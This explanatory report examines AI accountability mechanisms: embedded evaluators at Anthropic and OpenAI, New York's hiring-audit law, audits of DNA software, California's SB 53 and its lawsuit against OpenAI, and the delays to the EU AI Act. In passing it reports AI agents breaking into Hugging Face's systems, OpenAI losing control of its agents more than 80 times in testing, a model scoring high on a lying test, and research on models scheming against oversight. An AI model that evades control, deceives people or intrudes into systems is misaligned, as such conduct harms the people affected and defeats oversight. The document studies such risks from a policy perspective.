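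So far the accord has mostly dealt with the first stage of accountability, in which companies explain what they will do. It has made plans for the second stage, and for the third it relies on embarrassment, the companies' own boards and possible future laws. The first audit reports will be more informative than the December announcements, because they should show which standards the auditors used, who received the full results, and whether any auditor was willing to report that a company had failed.

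### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators and give them access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Six days later more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, accept no payment that depended on their findings, and do no other significant business with the company. They also asked companies to use several evaluators and let the evaluators publish their disagreements.

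Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside experts could instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR would send six people and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them.

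Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps other companies adopt AI. A nonprofit like METR can easily meet the open letter's condition about other business, but readers would want to know how much a consulting firm like Accenture earns from work connected with Anthropic's products.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models scheme against the people who control them. Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

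| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for a team of six | Its risk assessments, after any narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Limited access for a team of six over four months, covering training, testing and internal use | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, after any redactions, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

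NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. He still welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators are credible.

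#### What the evaluators can find out

Transluce's terms show how much a company can control without editing the report. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. An evaluator can only find problems in what it sees. Suppose a developer has 40 internal tests, four of which are badly flawed, and an evaluator reviews ten. If the evaluator picks the ten at random, it has a 70% chance of seeing at least one flawed test, but if the developer picks them, it can make sure the evaluator sees none.

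Transluce has some protection against this. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum has published for reporting on evaluators' independence, although nobody has yet agreed on a standard for the models' safety.

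The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. The agents that broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems earlier in the year were running in internal training and tests. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report. In 2024 OpenAI gave that committee authority to delay a release over safety concerns, so the committee could act on the finding, but outsiders might never know whether it had.

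In its four-part pilot, Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may need that right, since EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access could leave it without a definite answer.

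An inconclusive report could easily mislead people. A statement that Apollo found no evidence of scheming would be true whether Apollo had searched thoroughly or had been unable to look in the right places. Readers will need to know how likely Apollo was to find scheming if it was there.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks between August and October, its researchers studied the performance of released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

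METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what Anthropic removed. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

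These terms are better than no disclosure, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they can't check it. That is a problem for the idea that an oversight body can develop standards as it learns. Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. If METR learns from redacted data which measurements best predict danger, other researchers can't easily test that finding or build on it. A public regulator could use the same confidential data to write a public standard and require every developer to follow it, but METR has no such authority.

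Much of this work took place before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Its next reports may therefore be better informed. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. More access can't fully resolve that doubt, because an evaluator could see everything in the company and still be unable to make it change course.

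#### Judging a company by its own threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged Anthropic against a standard the company had set itself, an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

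This is good evidence against the strictest version of the standards-first view. METR reached a useful judgement without waiting for industry agreement, and Anthropic had little basis for objecting that the threshold was unfamiliar, because the company had written it. METR was also independent enough to disagree with Anthropic in public.

The word "plausible" reflects the lack of a usable threshold, which would have to specify how to measure acceleration as well as how much is too much. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace, the central estimate would be right on it, and an evaluator could put the company on either side by choosing a different method.

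METR also evaluates OpenAI's models, so it could ask both companies the same questions and report where their answers differ. Confidentiality rules may make that difficult, but even a common method for measuring how much AI speeds up research would be a first step towards a shared standard. For now, METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold it set for itself, but it can't require the company to treat that threshold as crossed.

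## Are written standards enough? Audits in New York and safety frameworks in California

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no agreed safety standards and no power to enforce their findings. New York City and California have at least put requirements into law. Their experience tests the hope that companies will answer for their conduct once their obligations are written down, which is the opposite of the institution-first view.

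In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and campaigners. They found that only some AI audits led to accountability, such as a product recall, redesign or policy change. But outside auditors usually had no legal right to the information they needed. A law that required companies to submit to audits and specified what auditors should measure might have led to accountability more often.

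### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

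The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.73. That falls short of the 80% rule used in discrimination cases, and the tool would have to recommend six more women to meet it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows the employer to publish the 0.73 and keep using the tool.

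Even this precise formula can miss what candidates care about, such as who gets an interview. Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, and the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The auditor has followed the rules, but the published ratio leaves out most of the gap in interviews.

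#### Who has to have an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how the law was working by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers couldn't tell whether this was widespread noncompliance, though it looks like it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and the interview and work experience 35% each, doesn't need an audit, but one that lets the same software reject half the applicants before anyone reads their applications does.

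Each employer decides whether the law covers its tools and doesn't have to publish its reasons. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, used a tool the law doesn't cover, or used no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit. That is 4.6% of the employers using covered tools if all 391 used them, 45% if only 40 did, and 100% if only those 18 did.

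Because of this discretion, the published audits may also make hiring software look fairer than it is. A rejected candidate could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer with a bad result has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

#### Who checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in the two years to June 2025. Candidates rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score, so they have little basis for a complaint. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters failed to reach the department.

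The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Since the law and the companies were the same, much of the difference probably came from how thoroughly each side checked. Some of it could also have come from differing definitions, because two reviewers might disagree about whether the law covered a particular tool.

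The size of the fines was probably not the main problem. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe $374,000. That is a large sum for many employers, but it does not deter those who expect never to be caught.

With a clearer definition, employers and candidates would have known who needed an audit, and better enforcement would have caught more of the employers that plainly needed one and had none. Neither change would have fixed the median score, because that flaw is in the measurement.

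### DNA software that passed its audits

New York's audit rules specified the calculation exactly but were vague about which software they covered. A standard for crime laboratory software had the opposite fault. It was fairly clear about which software a laboratory had to test, but much less clear about what the tests had to establish.

American laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA, often when a sample contains material from several people. An analyst estimates the number of contributors, and the software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. A wrongly high ratio could help convict an innocent person.

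Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated the tests as audits and asked whether they achieved the standard's purpose. They analysed the five reports they could find in a public repository. The reports ran to more than 280 pages and covered several versions of a program called STRmix.

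The researchers first split the standard into separate requirements and searched each report for passages that might satisfy them. Where the wording was unclear, they generally chose the most lenient reading. All five audits passed. They then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what a good audit should achieve, and compared the reports with those aims.

The audits fell short at every stage. Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors to each DNA sample, which an analyst wouldn't know in a real case and often gets wrong. In one New York City audit that used analysts' own estimates, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples with DNA from five people, and the software missed true contributors in several of those samples.

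The Maryland State Police reported that the software wrongly implicated people at rates of up to 1.3% and missed true contributors at rates of up to 16%. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected" but did not state what error rate would have been too high. None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample.

Sample sizes varied too. Maryland tested 17 mixtures of five people's DNA, while New York had tested 40. If each mixture counts as one trial and the software had made no errors, the formula used for the 500 refusals would support a claim that the error rate was below 16% in Maryland and 7% in New York. ASB 018 requires "sufficient" studies, so either sample size could pass.

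Jin and colleagues traced the gaps to particular features of the standard. The last column of the table below gives tighter requirements that broadly follow their recommendations.

| What the standard asks for | What a laboratory could do and still comply | A requirement that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and error rates | Report the rates without saying which are acceptable | State the highest acceptable rates before testing |
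| Test samples like those in the laboratory's casework | Never state which kinds of sample it handles | Publish the range first, then test across it |
| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Measure how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer |
| Determine the system's "limitations" | Finish without restricting use at all | List the types of sample the laboratory will not analyse |

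Judges have relied on both the limits of laboratories' testing and the standards. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A judge can't do that if the laboratory never set a range. In another case, the court counted compliance with the standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A weak standard can therefore do harm even when an institution has the power to act on it, because the institution may accept compliance and ask no further questions.

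The study has important limits. Three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed, and only the Maryland report claimed to comply with it. The researchers expected about 100 such reports to exist across the country, so the five may not be typical. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software. The study is good evidence of what the standard permits, but not of what it caused laboratories to do. Even so, a standard that older audits already met can't have required much improvement.

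This casts doubt on the idea that broad agreement will produce good standards. The board had to follow rules on openness, balance and consensus when it wrote ASB 018. People who disagree about an acceptable error rate can all agree that a laboratory should "address" errors, so seeking wider agreement may make such vague wording more likely.

### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk but leaves each developer to write most of the rules it must follow. Under the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

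The model must also bring about the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments under the framework and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours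 if somebody's life is in immediate danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and outside assessment. "Approaches" requires about as little as "address" does in ASB 018. The statute doesn't specify where a company must set a threshold or what it must do when a model reaches it. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

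A precise definition also doesn't guarantee that the state will hear about the right events. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported deaths, and it isn't obvious that their conduct fits the exception, so the cyberattack might not have been reportable. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported it under this law, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

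California's Attorney General enforces the act in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. There is no routine inspection. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to find violations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting only in 2030 so that the new auditing industry had time to grow. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

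### Alleged breaches of the frameworks

The first public allegation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

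OpenAI rejected this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

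OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because the model hadn't demonstrated it. The company had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. A framework with a rule on whether to assume a capability is present in cases of doubt would have settled much of the argument.

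The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public enforcement action over this model, although the state may have looked into it privately. The question came up again after the Hugging Face attack, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

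#### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian law dates from May and lists four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under this framework for three releases: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra.

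OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the law. This answer works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is defined almost the same way as the new framework's Tier 3, so a reader can work out the missing tier. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, which would leave no rating to convert into a tier.

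The new framework's wording also gives OpenAI some discretion. The company promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and sets no tiers for manipulation. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI promised a tier for every model, and whether the statute's duty to publish assessment results requires one anyway.

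The possible penalty is small. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counts separately. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher contrasts the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. If a court found that the company had broken its safety promises, the damage to its reputation might hurt it more than the fines.

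#### Choosing which promises to make binding

A company can also leave its more demanding promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published such a document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework because its requirements are easy to meet.

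A more charitable explanation is that a company may want to experiment with ambitious safety rules without risking a lawsuit each time it revises them. Making every promise binding could also discourage companies from promising much. Either way, the state can punish a company only for breaking the document it uses to comply with the law.

Gallagher also complains about Google. In February the company updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini. The updated version scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. The Midas Project is a campaigning group and its account is one-sided, but outsiders could settle this kind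 of dispute more easily if Google had published the further evaluations with the update.

#### California goes to court

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

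The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

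The complaint's first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A claim of unfair competition can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part. But California led its first big case with old, open-ended duties of the kind Learned Hand applied to the tugs, even though it had a new law written for frontier AI. One likely reason is that the older laws allow a court to order broad changes, while SB 53 provides for a capped fine for breaking rules the company wrote.

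Like the June order against Anthropic, the lawsuit shows that officials can act without an AI safety standard. But OpenAI can still argue that nobody had told it how secure a test environment must be. OpenAI itself wants clearer law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53.

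### What California has yet to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Its supporters never expected it to be a finished standard. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasoning, and the government checks their claims. The law imposes duties about process, with the promise that lawmakers will learn from the results. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows one way this could happen. Few people had reason to notice before February that a clause about autonomy was unclear, and now a legislature could fix it.

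According to the report, California must still decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort through information about incidents. The report also calls for better evaluation and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but these choices will affect their new employers.

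The first choice is partly about definitions. If a developer finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the model could fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to such definitions by January 2027. The department should prefer definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders would struggle to verify whether New York's rule applies, because it depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score.

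The second choice matters more for disputes like those over OpenAI. California could require every framework to state what counts as reaching a threshold, who decides, and what happens when the evidence is unclear, while letting the company set the threshold. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. But legislators wouldn't need technical knowledge of AI to require a company to explain what its own rule means.

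### Vague, self-written or unenforced

A written standard can fail because its wording is vague, because the company it binds wrote it, or because nobody enforces it. Most of these cases have more than one of these faults, so it is hard to tell which one caused the failure.

| Standard | Wording | Written by | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Exact formula, vague scope | The city | Mostly waits for complaints |
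| ASB 018 | Vague | A standards board | Judges may consider compliance |
| Safety frameworks under SB 53 | Varies, with disputed passages | Each developer | Attorney General, no known penalty under the act |
| xAI's limit on lying | Exact number | xAI | None at the time |

The last row comes from an episode in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was an exact number, so vague wording can't fully explain the release. But xAI both wrote the rule and decided what it covered, and nobody could overrule it, so the episode doesn't show whether the problem was that xAI wrote the rule or that nobody else enforced it.

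Nobody can tell from websites how many employers lack an audit because the law's definition excludes the way they use hiring software, and how many because they aren't complying. New York could find out by inspecting employers at random. Suppose officials visit 100 employers and find that 30 use no hiring software, 40 use it in ways the law doesn't cover, and 30 use it in ways the law does cover, of which 10 have posted an audit. Perfect enforcement would produce 20 more audits. The 40 employers whose use isn't covered would need an audit only if the city changed the definition.

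Several reviewers could test a standard for vagueness by independently applying it to the same evidence. They could judge, for instance, whether OpenAI's framework, as it stood in February, required the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If they split evenly, the wording would be at fault, but if nearly all said yes, the more serious problem would be that there is no one to act on their view.

The effect of letting companies write their own rules is harder to isolate, but SB 53 offers a rough comparison. The legislature wrote some of its duties, such as reporting an incident within 15 days, and companies write others in their own frameworks. The Attorney General enforces both, with the same maximum penalty. If companies reliably met the state's deadlines but kept finding exceptions to equally precise promises of their own, that would suggest that who writes a rule affects whether companies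 follow it. The comparison would need duties and promises that are about equally burdensome, because filing a report is much easier than delaying a model.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute requires the office to anonymise and combine the information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which developers had followed their own frameworks.

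## What waiting for standards costs: the European Union's AI Act

California let developers write most of the details of their own duties. For much of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Union (EU) instead asked technical committees to write the details before the duties began. The committees fell behind. On 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start, an amendment took effect that postponed them by 16 months.

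The postponed rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, are high-risk because of how people use them. Others are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. A separate part of the Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Those duties began on schedule in August 2025, although much less of the detail had been settled.

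### From a request to a presumption of compliance

The Act describes what high-risk systems must achieve in broad terms. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests and procedures. The EU has used them for product rules since 1985, as McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*. For AI, the process has six steps:

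1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a request, consults interested groups and puts the draft to a committee of member states for a vote.
2. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accept the request, and their joint committee on AI writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft and send comments. Other groups, such as trade unions and consumer organisations, can comment too.
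4. The committee revises the draft, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but without one, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to persuade the authority that its own way of measuring accuracy was appropriate. If there is a cited standard, the company can instead show that it ran the tests the standard describes, and an authority that still has doubts must explain what is wrong.

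The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce something inadequate. These specifications give companies the same presumption. The EU has tried this with medical devices. McFadden and colleagues report that the Commission credited common specifications with improving patient safety, while critics complained that they were more onerous than the law itself. The Commission had no common specifications ready for high-risk AI by the summer of 2026. Writing them would have required much of the expertise that the standards committee was short of.

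### Almost three and a half years to the first standard

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and gave the standards bodies until April 2025. A Council of the European Union timeline shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to read the standards and change their products. The extension arguably also weakened the case for using the fallback, because the standards bodies were no longer past their deadline.

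In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote in step 4 if the national bodies approved a draft in step 3. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said that the committee would deal with any comments on the draft in the next version of the standard. This saved time, but if a trade union spotted a serious flaw in the draft, companies might use the flawed version before it was corrected.

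The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft went out for comment on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records. The citation came 41 months after the original request.

EN 18286 covers how a company should set up and maintain a quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for keeping its products within the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards. The seller of hiring software can now learn from EN 18286 how to organise its checks, but not how to test accuracy. The standard on managing risk was still a draft out for comment in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*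 (2026) shows.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the proposal, the start of the high-risk duties would depend on when the standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines were ready, subject to a final deadline. Parliament and the member states replaced this mechanism with fixed dates.

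| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the same confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

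The proposal would have given the committee drafting the standards some control over when the rules applied. If the Commission had confirmed on 2 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules on hiring software would have applied from 2 July. A three-month delay by the committee would have postponed them by three months. Delay beyond 2 June 2027 would have gained companies no extra time. The fixed dates removed the incentive to draft slowly, but they also gave companies the longest postponement that the proposal had allowed.

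Negotiators had expected to agree in April 2026, but Mondaq (2026) reported that disagreements over products already covered by EU safety law held them up. If the talks had run a few weeks longer, the original duties would have applied, at least briefly.

The EU had tied its duties to both standards and institutions, and delays in both led to the postponement. Besides the late standards, the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The postponement is therefore weaker evidence for the standards-first view than it first appears, because even with finished standards, some countries would have had nobody to enforce the rules.

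#### The case for waiting

Companies said they could not comply with requirements that nobody had written down. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but proposed a delay four months later.

The complaint was partly exaggerated, because the Act did contain the requirements. But companies lacked an officially accepted way to meet them, which mattered especially to small firms. A small firm might spend €200,000 on testing and documents based on its best guess, then find that the standard calls for different tests that cost another €100,000. A large competitor could absorb this easily, and may also have had an employee on the drafting committee who could tell it what to expect.

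The missing standards affected some products more directly. Manufacturers may sometimes assess their own products instead of paying a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to certify products. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's main requirements for such systems. Until those documents exist, the manufacturer has to use a notified body, even if its product is safe.

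#### The case against waiting

The main objection is that a company that dislikes a law can benefit from slow work on the standards, and companies supply much of the expertise on standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has dealt with a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts.

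None of this shows that anyone delayed the work on purpose. A lack of resources is a more ordinary explanation. McFadden and colleagues warned in 2021, before the drafting began, that the standards bodies' resources fell far short of their ambitions for AI, and suggested a faster procedure. The work was also new and technically difficult. But the incentive to delay exists either way, and the EU has now shown that it will move a fixed date when standards are late. A company hoping for a second postponement has some reason to think it might get one.

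Waiting also harms the people the law is meant to protect. Suppose a hiring tool screens 25,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them because of a flaw that the new duties would have exposed. Over 16 months it would wrongly reject 4,000 people. Existing discrimination and data protection laws still apply to such a tool, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to use them, as New York found.

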